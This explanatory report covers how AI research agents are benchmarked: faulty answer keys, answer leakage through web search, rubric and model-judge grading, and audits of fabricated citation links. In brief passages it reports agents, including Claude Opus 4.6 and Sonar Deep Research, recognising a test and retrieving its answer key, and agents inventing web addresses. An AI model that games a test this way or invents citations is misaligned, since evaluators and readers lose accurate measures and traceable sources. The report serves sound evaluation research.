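If the answer key to a 100-question exam has ten wrong answers, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90. If a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and a share *ρ* of the answers in the key are wrong, its expected score is about *a*(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* at 10 percent, a system that is right 60 percent of the time scores about 54. The formula assumes that the wrong answers in the key are spread evenly across easy and hard questions, and that a system's mistakes rarely match them.

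Zhai and colleagues, from Alibaba, give an example from computer science about speculative decoding, a method in which a draft model proposes each word and a target model accepts or rejects it. The target accepts a word with probability min(1, *P*target/*P*draft), where each *P* is the probability that model assigns to the word. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that computer hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles, so a model that answered 1 was marked wrong. An engineer who measured the rate on real machines might defend the original answer, so the dispute is partly about what the question meant.

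The exam's screening process tended to collect questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions that current models can answer and 1,000 that they can't, and that 5 percent of the keys in each group are wrong. The screen rejects 950 of the easy questions because the models' answers match the keys. It keeps the other 50 because the models' correct answers don't match the wrong keys. It also keeps all 1,000 hard questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. Of the 1,050 remaining questions, 100, or 9.5 percent, have wrong keys that expert reviewers then have to find.

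Several reviews reported wrong answers in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, including a 2025 audit of the chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. Zhai and colleagues then checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the explanation for that answer, and several models attempted the question eight times each. In-house experts then made the decision. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the flawed ones, producing 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed in doubt, often because settling them would require a rarer specialist or an assumption that the question did not state.

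Many of the 1,143 corrections changed only the explanation of an answer, which does not affect the score. Zhai and colleagues measured the effect of the rest by testing seven models on the text questions before and after correction. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4 to 43.3 percent on the whole exam, and from 14.4 to 52.5 percent on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Most of the models gained about 26 percent as much on the whole exam as on the changed questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect the score.

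Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 38.2 percent of the biology and medicine answers and 36.8 percent of the mathematics answers to be wrong.

The corrections raised all seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points, so the original exam was a poor measure of how much these models knew. The models stayed in the same order, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.6 second, but the gaps between models changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points.

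The faults also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Phan and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence and reported a calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after correction, because many of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

Zhai and colleagues' process may have exaggerated the gains somewhat. Model answers helped to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the process was still more likely to catch a wrong answer key when the models already had the right answer. Alibaba also makes Qwen3-Max, one of the models compared, although that model's gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones.

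### Answers within the agent's reach

Answer leakage means that a test's answers appear on pages that the agent can reach or that its developer used in training. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers publish benchmarks for others to use, users upload copies, and papers print sample questions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists 27 of GAIA's Level 1 questions. An agent that searches for the wording of a question may land on such a page.

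Mialon and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by choosing GAIA answers that did not appear in plain text online. They expected this protection to wear off, and called static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making". OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its February 2025 GAIA result that the answers had leaked widely and that it had blocked several websites or addresses. It did not list them or say how many questions were affected.

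*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents retrieve leaked answers. The researchers work at Scale AI, and some of them helped build Humanity's Last Exam. Between mid-May and mid-June 2025, they ran three Perplexity agents on the exam, recorded every source the agents retrieved, and checked those sources for copies of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The agents retrieved copies for 84, 86 and 80 questions, about 3.4 percent of the exam in each case. In one log, Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough of the three, worked out a wrong answer, then found the answer key and switched to its answer.

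Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the questions with leaked answers than on the rest. Those questions could also have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. These questions are 3.4 percent of the exam, so the drop lowers the overall score by about half a point. That is small compared with the effect of tools or wrong answer keys, but it can decide which of two close competitors sets a record.

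The researchers also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. Those agents may still have found answers elsewhere. Wang and colleagues checked a wider range of pages in 2026, including exam-preparation sites, using mainly medical tests and an open-source agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. They separated three kinds of leak:

- The search results contain an address that points to the benchmark, such as a dataset's page.
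- The agent opens a page that contains the question, or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

Leaks were most common on older tests. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, Tongyi's agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. When those were the only pages with leaked content it had opened for a question, it answered correctly 97.5 percent of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another medical test. Tongyi's agent found leaked answers for only three of the 149 medical questions taken from Humanity's Last Exam.

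Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 percentage points, based on those 149 questions. The agent answered 24.8 percent of them correctly, but only 20.8 percent of the 77 for which it encountered no leak of any kind. The comparison is valid only if the 77 were as hard as the rest, and a score from 77 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. On both MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored more than 4 points higher on questions without any leak. The most likely reason is that the questions differed in difficulty, so the 4-point estimate is weak evidence. Han and colleagues' estimate of about half a point is stronger, because they tested the same questions with and without the leaking site.

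When the answer key is wrong, an agent that copies leaked answers gets the mark, whereas an agent that reasons correctly loses it. On the imaginary exam with ten wrong answers in its key, a score above 90 would itself be a sign that the agent had seen the key.

### The correction to Claude Opus 4.6's score

Anthropic's changelog for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a developer can correct for leaks after publication. Anthropic first reported that the multi-agent version of the model correctly answered 1,099 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions (86.81 percent). An improved detection process then flagged 11 of the answers as unintended solutions. In a few runs, the model had recognised the test and obtained the test's answers.

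Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly, so its number of correct answers fell by three, to 1,096, and its score fell to 86.57 percent.

Running the 11 questions again was fairer than marking all the answers wrong, which would have given 1,088 correct answers and a score of 85.94 percent. The model got eight right on the new run, which shows that it could find most of the answers without the leak. Anthropic was harsher with the single-agent version, marking three newly flagged answers wrong without another run, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. Each correction reduced the number of correct answers by three.

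Anthropic made a similar correction on Humanity's Last Exam. It blocked a list of sites before the test, used another Claude model to review every transcript for signs of leaked answers, and had people check the transcripts that the model flagged. The improved process found three more cases, and the score with tools fell from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

These changes are far smaller than the margin of error on either test, so they don't change any conclusion about the model. They show, however, that Anthropic's first check missed cases. Outside readers cannot tell how many the second check missed, or how many similar cases remain in the scores of developers who have published no correction.

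### Blocked sites, private questions and fixed collections

Blocking known sites takes little effort and leaves the rest of the web open, but testers can block only the copies they know about. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face entirely, the agents' overall scores fell only modestly. When they instead limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, the fall was particularly visible for Sonar Deep Research. Later pages may contain answers or discussions of the questions, but some may contain legitimate new research, so the larger fall doesn't measure leakage alone. A blocklist can also remove useful sources, such as material on Hugging Face that an agent might properly need for a question about machine learning.

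Keeping questions private protects better against copies on the web. Scale AI describes a held-out set for Humanity's Last Exam, which the organisers use periodically to check for overfitting, meaning better performance on the public questions than on new ones like them. If a model scored 60 percent on the public set and 50 percent on an equally difficult private set, the gap would suggest that it had learned the public answers. GAIA's protection is weaker because it withholds 300 answers but publishes the questions, so anyone can solve them and post the results. However, outsiders cannot check private questions. Zhai and colleagues could correct Humanity's Last Exam only because its questions and answers were public.

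Agents can be tested on a fixed collection of documents, like the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, instead of the open web. The organisers can search the collection for copies of the test and remove them, but the score no longer reflects how well an agent copes with the changing and unreliable web that its users face.

Blocking sites or using a fixed collection cannot remove answers that a model learned in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported that some base models, which have not gone through the final stages of training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from tests in a group of 20 benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

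Turning search off gives a rough check on how much a model already knew. Tongyi's agent scored 89.0 percent on MedQA without search and 91.3 percent with it, so nearly all of its score came from the model itself, and MedQA reveals little about how well the agent searches. The comparison can't distinguish medical knowledge from memorised answers. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same agent rose from 15.4 to 24.8 percent with search, so search contributed much more there.

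Publishing the search logs and the list of blocked sites lets others look for leaks the tester missed. Han and colleagues released their complete logs, and Anthropic published the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam. Readers cannot repeat OpenAI's check on GAIA from its footnote.

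## Grading a long report for quality and coverage

Long reports have no answer key, unlike short-answer benchmark questions. Two good reports on whether 30 km/h limits reduced road injuries could cover different cities, give different weight to the same studies and still be equally useful to the reader.

Test designers use two main substitutes for an answer key. Some compare each new report with a reference report on the same task, and others check it against a rubric written by experts. With either method, a model usually does the grading.

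### From a rubric to a score

The rubric below is for the invented speed-limit example. It follows the format of *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. A negative weight means the criterion describes a mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the university evaluation's figure of 10 percent | +10 | Met | Met |
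| Explains the adjustment for lighter traffic | +5 | Met | Met |
| Covers at least two other cities | +5 | Unmet | Met |
| Links each figure to the study behind it | +5 | Met | Met |
| Presents city hall's 25 percent as the effect of the limit | −10 | Unmet | Met |

The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria a report meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 25 here. Report A gets 20/25, or 80 percent. Report B covers more cities but repeats the press release's mistake, so it gets (25 − 10)/25, or 60 percent. A negative total counts as zero.

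DRACO also has an unweighted pass rate, the share of criteria a report handles correctly. Both reports pass four out of five, so they tie at 80 percent. Report A's lead in the weighted score depends entirely on how heavily the expert penalized the mistake. With a weight of −20 on the last criterion, Report B's weighted score would fall to 20 percent.

### DeepResearch Bench

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares reports with a reference report. It has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. To reflect what people ask, it uses the same mix of topics as 44,019 research requests found among 96,147 queries to a chatbot with web search. Specialists with doctorates or long experience in each field wrote the tasks.

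The benchmark gives two grades. RACE, the grade for quality, covers comprehensiveness, depth of insight, instruction-following and readability. For each task, the judge first weights these four dimensions and writes detailed criteria for each. It then marks the new report and the reference report side by side on every criterion. If *T* is the new report's weighted mark and *R* is the reference's, the score is *T*/(*T* + *R*), usually multiplied by 100. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges gave nearly every report a high mark when they graded it alone.

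A report as good as its reference scores 50 on RACE. If the judge gave the reference 8 out of 10 and the new report 7.2, the new report would score 47.4, and even a perfect 10 would score only 55.6. RACE scores therefore bunch together, and a small gap can reflect a sizeable difference in marks. In the first results, OpenAI's deep research scored 46.98 and Perplexity's scored 42.25, which correspond to roughly 89 and 73 percent of the reference's marks.

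Gemini's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored highest, at 48.88. Earlier reports from the same product served as the references, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge. This could favour Google, although human experts ranked the systems similarly.

RACE's four dimensions don't include accuracy, and the researchers removed the citation formatting from each report before the judge read it. A fluent report full of invented figures could therefore score well. The second grade, FACT, covers part of this gap. A model extracts each statement that has a link, removes duplicates, fetches the linked page and decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs that pass, and "effective citations" is the average number per report that pass. Neither measure includes statements without links.

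A system can do well on one grade and badly on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary web search had the highest citation accuracy, 94.04 percent, and the lowest quality score, 28.48. Gemini's agent had a citation accuracy of 81.44 percent, but its reports contained far more supported statements than any other system's, with 111 effective citations per report. The generated reports are public, which has let other researchers audit their links.

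By May 2026 the top score on Wizwand's *Report Synthesis on DeepResearch Bench (DRB)* was 50.6, for Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3 Pro at 49.6. The list omits AI-Q and MS-Agent, the open-source systems that led the benchmark's own ranking that month. Taken at face value, the scores mean that the best listed system had only just overtaken reports that Gemini's agent wrote in April 2025. Perhaps progress was slow, or perhaps the judge's scores no longer differed much between good reports.

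Scores from the second half of 2026 are on a different scale. According to the maintainers' project page, Ayanami0730's *DeepResearch Bench*, Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, so they replaced it as judge with GPT-5.5. They started a new leaderboard and stopped accepting results from the old judge after 1 June.

*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that leading products now score too high on existing tests to be told apart. Its harder benchmark has agents derive figures from many sources. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on web tools for agents, describes each task as a grid of eight entities by eight aspects, with a judge grading each cell separately. The rubric also specifies when the correct answer is that the information is unavailable.

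### FINDER

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO, combines both methods in a benchmark called FINDER. Seven experts rewrote the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks to specify length, scope and format, and added 419 checklist items, three to five per task. This checklist is coarser than that of ResearchRubrics, another test of long reports, which has 20 to 43 criteria per task according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model.

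Three products appear in both sets of results.

| System | Quality, DeepResearch Bench (June 2025) | Citation accuracy, DeepResearch Bench (%) | Quality, FINDER (December 2025) | Citation accuracy, FINDER (%) | Checklist pass rate, FINDER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.44 | 50.95 | 57.09 | 63.01 |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 46.98 | 77.96 | 46.25 | 65.98 | 57.52 |
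| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 90.24 | 41.62 | 5.25 | 51.55 |

Gemini led FINDER on quality, and OpenAI's o3 system led on citation accuracy. Quality scores barely changed between the two tests, but citation accuracy fell for all three systems, by far the most for Perplexity. The OPPO team suggests that FINDER's longer prompts demand denser reasoning and stricter citation, which may explain the smaller falls.

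Perplexity's figure looks more like a measurement error. FINDER counts 29 effective citations per Perplexity report. If those were 5.25 percent of all citations, each report would contain more than 550 cited statements, compared with about 35 in the earlier test. The pipeline may have misread the format of Perplexity's links, so the 5.25 percent figure is poor evidence about the product.

The checklist and the quality score also rank the systems differently. Tongyi DeepResearch came last of the 13 entries on quality, with a score of 30.06, but second on the checklist, with a pass rate of 67.54 percent. The rank correlation between the two measures across all 13 entries is about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A buyer choosing between these systems would need to know whether a high score meant that a report met the stated requirements or that the judge preferred it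 in a comparison.

### DRACO and its judges

Perplexity built DRACO from 1,000 difficult requests that users sent to its Deep Research in September and October 2025. It counted a request as difficult if the user gave the answer a thumbs-down or showed dissatisfaction afterwards. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, for example by adding a time period or a second company to compare. After filtering and review, 100 tasks in ten fields remained.

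Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a model. Each task has 39.3 criteria on average, and about half of them check specific facts. The rest cover breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citation of primary sources. Only 415 of the 3,934 criteria are penalties, but some are severe. A report can lose 500 points for dangerous medical advice, while most criteria are worth 20 or less.

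Perplexity's own product came first. The table gives each system's score under three different judges, all from Perplexity's tests in early 2026.

| System | Output tokens per task | Gemini 3 Pro as judge (%) | GPT-5.2 as judge (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 8,807 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 14,314 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
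| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code | 8,143 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 22,066 | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 24,944 | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code | 6,174 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 12,615 | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

Some design choices worked against Perplexity's agent. The tasks came from requests that had gone badly for Perplexity, and the experts had to revise the rubric whenever the agent scored above 90 percent on a task. Other choices may have helped it. Perplexity picked the main judge, set up the plain Claude models that it compared with its own agent, and drew the tasks from people who already used its product. The result would be more convincing if it came from a tester without a product in the ranking.

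Changing the judge changed every score, in some cases by more than 25 points. Only the top four systems kept the same order across judges, although *DRACO* describes the order of the systems as stable. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, but lost to it by 9.3 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

Changing the judge from Gemini 3 Pro to Sonnet 4.5 raised the scores of the two plain Claude models by 10 and 12 points, but raised the score of Gemini's agent by only 2.4 and slightly lowered the scores of both of OpenAI's. Sonnet may score writing that resembles its own higher, or it may detect real strengths that Gemini 3 Pro missed. Only human grades for the same reports could settle this. Perplexity chose its judge based on an internal study, but the paper does not include that study's results.

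The choice of judge matters for the newer scores, because most come from Anthropic grading Claude models with Claude Opus 4.6. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 23 June, ranks Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 third with 80.4 percent. OpenRouter, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, gave Opus 4.8 only 58.8 percent. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to grade Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and warned that its scores are not directly comparable with those in the DRACO paper. It graded only the final report, whereas Perplexity had graded the full transcript of the agent's work.

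### FutureSearch's stored web

Two runs of the same agent can also differ because the web changed between them. FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, tries to remove this problem in a similarly named benchmark, Deep Research Bench. Each of its 169 tasks has a curated answer and between 10,000 and 100,000 stored web pages.

When the agent searches, the system sends the query to a live search engine, discards any result it has no stored copy of, writes new snippets from the stored text and returns the list in Google's format. As the live ranking drifts away from the fixed set of stored pages, later models may get fewer useful results than earlier ones did.

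The benchmark grades answers to research tasks and ignores the quality of the prose. Epoch AI's page on the method, *DeepResearchBench*, lists a limit of 50 actions per attempt and several scoring rules. Some tasks are scored as right or wrong. Others are scored by precision, the share of the agent's answers that are correct, or recall, the share of the correct answers that the agent found. If 12 cities meet a condition and the agent lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 50 percent. F1, which combines the two as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), is 60 percent.

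On FutureSearch's list as of 10 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.553 out of 1, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.549) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.548). GPT-5.5 scored 0.540 and the older o3 scored 0.452. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.502, although on DRACO each Opus release from 4.6 to 4.8 improved on the one before. More reasoning did not reliably help either, as GPT-5 scored 0.481 at high effort and 0.496 at low effort. The list includes no models released after 10 June, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

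### How well model judges agree with experts

Du and colleagues tested their judge on reports that four agents wrote for the 50 Chinese tasks. For each task, three people with master's degrees and relevant knowledge scored the reports, and more than 70 people took part in all. For each pair of reports on the same task, the researchers checked whether the judge and the expert preferred the same one, which would happen half the time by chance.

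RACE agreed with the experts on 71.3 percent of the pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 68.4 percent. A model that scored each report without the criteria or the reference agreed with them on 58.9 percent. The full method is clearly better than a plain prompt, but its lead of about 3 points over the experts could easily be chance, because four reports give six pairs per task and there were only 300 pairs.

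Experts disagreed with each other on nearly one pair of reports in three, so a single grade, whether from a person or a machine, is weak evidence of which of two reports is better. Averages are steadier. The agents' average scores from RACE and from the experts had a correlation of 0.995, but that figure is based on only four agents, and the plain prompt reached 0.989.

Before adopting GPT-5.5 as the judge, the maintainers repeated the check with the same human scores. Its judgments matched the experts' on 73.0 percent of pairs, a higher rate than the old judge's, but the correlation between average scores fell to 0.897.

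*DR-Arena* (2026) compares an automated ranking of agents with Search Arena, a public leaderboard based on ordinary users' preferences. Across six agents, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, which is what you would get if they differed only in the order of two adjacent agents. Agreement with users is a weaker standard than agreement with experts, because users may like a report that a specialist would recognise as wrong.

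These studies compare preferences. In the DeepResearch Bench check, the experts and the model scored reports on the same four dimensions, so high agreement shows that their preferences are similar. The experts were not asked to trace claims back to the sources, and an error that both missed would count as agreement.

### Whether longer reports score higher

A researcher could test for length bias by giving the judge two versions of the same report, one padded with repetition, and comparing the scores. DRACO offers only indirect evidence. OpenAI's o3 system and Gemini's agent produced the most text, about 25,000 and 22,000 tokens per task, and both scored well below Perplexity's agent, which produced about 9,000. Across the seven systems in the table, output length is essentially unrelated to score under the main judge.

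The systems differ in much more than length, so weaker research in the longer reports could be hiding a preference for longer text. Rubrics also give agents a reason to write more. DRACO has about 35 criteria per task that can add to the score and four that can reduce it. An extra paragraph may meet another criterion, and it lowers the score only if it contains one of the listed mistakes. FACT's count of effective citations also grows with length, but citation accuracy does not.

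### Relevant studies that the report leaves out

A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. If they had not heard of a large Spanish evaluation of speed limits, a report would get the same score whether or not it found that evaluation. On DRACO's criteria for breadth and depth, Perplexity's agent scored 73.1 percent with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's o3 system scored 51.4 percent. Those scores measure coverage of the points the experts anticipated, which may be a small part of the literature.

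Published expert reviews provide a more independent list. If a review cites 40 studies and the agent's report cites 12 of them, the report's recall is 30 percent. *TaxoBench* (2026) applies this idea to seven deep-research products, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. It compares their work with expert taxonomies, which sort the research on a topic into branches, to test whether an agent can both find and organise the literature. *DeepResearch Bench II*, a February 2026 follow-up to the first benchmark, turns expert-written articles into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria. One group of these covers information recall, so a report loses marks for leaving out facts that the expert's article contained.

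A low recall score may understate an agent's coverage, because reviewers choose what to cite and some of the 28 missing studies may be minor or out of date. The agent may also have found good work published after the review. A high score can mislead too. Expert reviews are often online, so an agent that opens the review can copy its reference list, which is another form of answer leakage. Testers would need to block the review and any page that reproduces it.

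### The quality of the sources chosen

FACT gives a citation full credit if the cited page supports the statement, so a content farm that repeats a claim counts as much as the study that established it. Anthropic's human testers noticed its early agents choosing content farms over more authoritative sources. Yu and colleagues use "sourcing bias" for the related tendency to trust early or prominent sources without checking them against others that disagree.

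DRACO measures source quality more directly, with an average of 4.8 criteria per task on citations to primary documents, such as a company's official filing. These were among the hardest criteria to meet. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, the systems scored between 42.1 and 64.6 percent on them, compared with 58.1 to 90.3 percent on presentation. Gemini's agent had one of the widest gaps, scoring 87.1 percent on presentation and 51.5 percent on citations.

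Machine-written pages made to attract search traffic or citations are harder to catch. A criterion that names a primary document penalises the agent for not citing that document, but it doesn't penalise citing a machine-written page elsewhere in the report. FACT also doesn't check whether different pages have independent evidence. If ten automated news sites copied the city hall's press release, a report could cite all ten for the 25 percent fall in injuries, and FACT would count ten effective citations.

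## Checking that the cited sources exist

Language models sometimes cite web addresses that have never worked. In the speed-limit example, a report might link the 10 percent figure to an address that contains the university's name and a plausible year, although the university never published anything there. This is a fabricated link. A stale link is one that used to work but no longer does, perhaps because the university reorganised its website.

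A reader who clicks on a stale or fabricated link gets an error message. An agent that cites a stale link may have read the page or found it in an out-of-date search index. But if the agent made up the address, the reader can't tell where the claim came from.

### Auditing the links in a report

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, describe a procedure for auditing links that needs no model judge:

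1. Extract every web address from the report.
2. Request each address and note the status code that the server returns. A code of 200 means that the page loaded, and 404 means that the server found no such page.
3. Set aside pages that return 403, which means that the server refused the request. Academic publishers often refuse requests from automated programs.
4. Look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages.
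5. Sort the links into live, stale (dead, with an archived copy), probably fabricated (dead, with no archived copy) and unknown.

If the university's evaluation has disappeared but the archive has a copy from 2024, the page existed and the reader can open the copy.

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that automates the check. It treats only a 404 as a dead link and labels timeouts and other errors as unknown. In their main audit, however, they counted every error except 403 as a dead link.

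### Results for ten systems

The main audit used reports that Du and colleagues collected in 2025 for DeepResearch Bench. Rao and colleagues give a total of 53,090 links from ten systems, but the counts they list for those systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably covers all 23 systems in the collection.

| System | Links | Dead (%) | Probably fabricated (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
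| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
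| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per report. At these rates, about 15 were probably fabricated and 6 were stale. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, of which one or two were probably fabricated and about three were stale. If the fabricated links were scattered at random, 23 percent of OpenAI's reports would contain none. A reader who opened ten random links would have about a 76 percent chance of finding a fabricated one in a Gemini report and a 30 percent chance in an OpenAI report.

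Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents fabricate links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7 percent against 4.8 percent. That gap comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73 percent of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent fabricated links less often than the average for ordinary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fabricated only 4.8 percent of its links with ordinary search, so the model alone does not explain the Gemini agent's 13.3 percent. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of addresses it has seen, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They could not check either idea without access to the systems.

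The audit left out 13 of the 23 systems. For three of these, including Nvidia's AI-Q, every link counted as fabricated, and Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that the systems had not really searched the web. The audit could also be at fault, since it had no valid result showing whether those links were live or dead. Claude's Research is missing because the collection held only one link from it. The ten systems in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have done better in later audits.

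### Differences between fields

Rao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 with ordinary search on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions that experts in 32 fields wrote. Of the 168,021 links the models gave, 8.2 percent were dead, counting both stale and fabricated links. The rate ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology.

In healthcare and medicine, 10.8 percent of links were dead, and Rao and colleagues call the field consistently problematic. Most of the problem came from Claude, which had 17.4 percent dead links in that field compared with 4.0 percent in mathematics. GPT-5.1 had 7.1 percent in healthcare, below its average of 8.5 percent across all fields.

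These links came from the lists of sources in each provider's response data, not from the text of the answers. A search engine presumably returned most of them, so few are likely to be invented. The differences between fields may mainly reflect how quickly pages on a subject move or disappear.

The ranking of the models also depends on how links to one website are counted. GPT-5.1 cited Reddit 15,273 times, and Reddit limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues counted all of these links as live after checking some by hand. Without the Reddit links, GPT-5.1's share of dead links rises from 8.5 to 10.4 percent, above Claude's 9.4 percent.

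### How reliable the fabricated count is

Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge that the Wayback Machine has not copied every page. If a real page disappears before the archive copies it, the audit counts its address as fabricated, which makes the rate too high.

The size of this error depends on how much of the web the archive covers. Let *S* be the share of links that are dead but have an archived copy, *F* the share that are dead and have no archived copy, and *c* the share of real dead pages that the archive holds. Real dead pages then make up *S*/*c* of all links, and the audit wrongly counts *S*(1 − *c*)/*c* of all links as fabricated. The true fabrication rate is *F* − *S*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

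Nobody has measured *c* for the pages that these agents cite. If it were 80 percent, Gemini's fabrication rate would fall from 13.3 to 12.0 percent and OpenAI's from 3.5 to about 1.9 percent. At 65 percent, Gemini's would be 10.5 percent and OpenAI's about zero. The finding that Gemini's agent fabricated many links is therefore fairly secure, but most of OpenAI's apparent fabrications could be real pages that the archive missed.

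The age of the reports adds to the problem. Rao and colleagues published their results in April 2026, so some links may have been close to a year old when the team tested them. They cite a Pew Research Center study that found a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. Some stale links probably worked when the agent cited them, and some pages that have since vanished without an archived copy count as fabricated. Testing each link on the day the agent writes the report would avoid most of this error.

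Four OpenAI models had no stale links. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generated addresses without relying on search results. The addresses may instead have carried tracking codes, which some services add to the end of a link, and the archive might hold only the plain addresses. An auditor should remove these codes before looking for an archived copy.

Other errors make the measured fabrication rate too low. Some websites return their home page with a status code of 200 when an address doesn't exist, so an invented address there counts as live. Invented addresses can also go undetected on publishers' websites that block robots. Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to open 383 links that had returned 403, and classed 99.7 percent as not dead, but only 15.9 percent showed the actual page. Another 83.8 percent showed a paywall or a block, which proves that the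 website is running but not that the cited article exists.

Because errors occur in both directions, the published rates are estimates rather than lower bounds. A person checking a single report can settle many doubtful cases by searching for the page's title and opening blocked pages in an ordinary browser.

### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues gave the same three models urlhealth as a tool and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude and GPT-5.1 could check and replace links while they wrote, but Gemini wrote each answer first and checked the links in a separate step.

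| Model | Dead links without the tool (%) | Dead links with the tool (%) | Probably fabricated, detailed results (%) | Unknown, detailed results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20.2 |

The headline result is that dead links fell below 1 percent for all three models, but the detailed results for GPT-5.1 show 2.4 percent (0.6 percent stale and 1.8 percent probably fabricated). Those results cover every link the model proposed, so they may include some that it later removed. GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0 percent is also nearly twice its rate in the larger audit, even though urlhealth's definition of a dead link is narrower. The tool clearly helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

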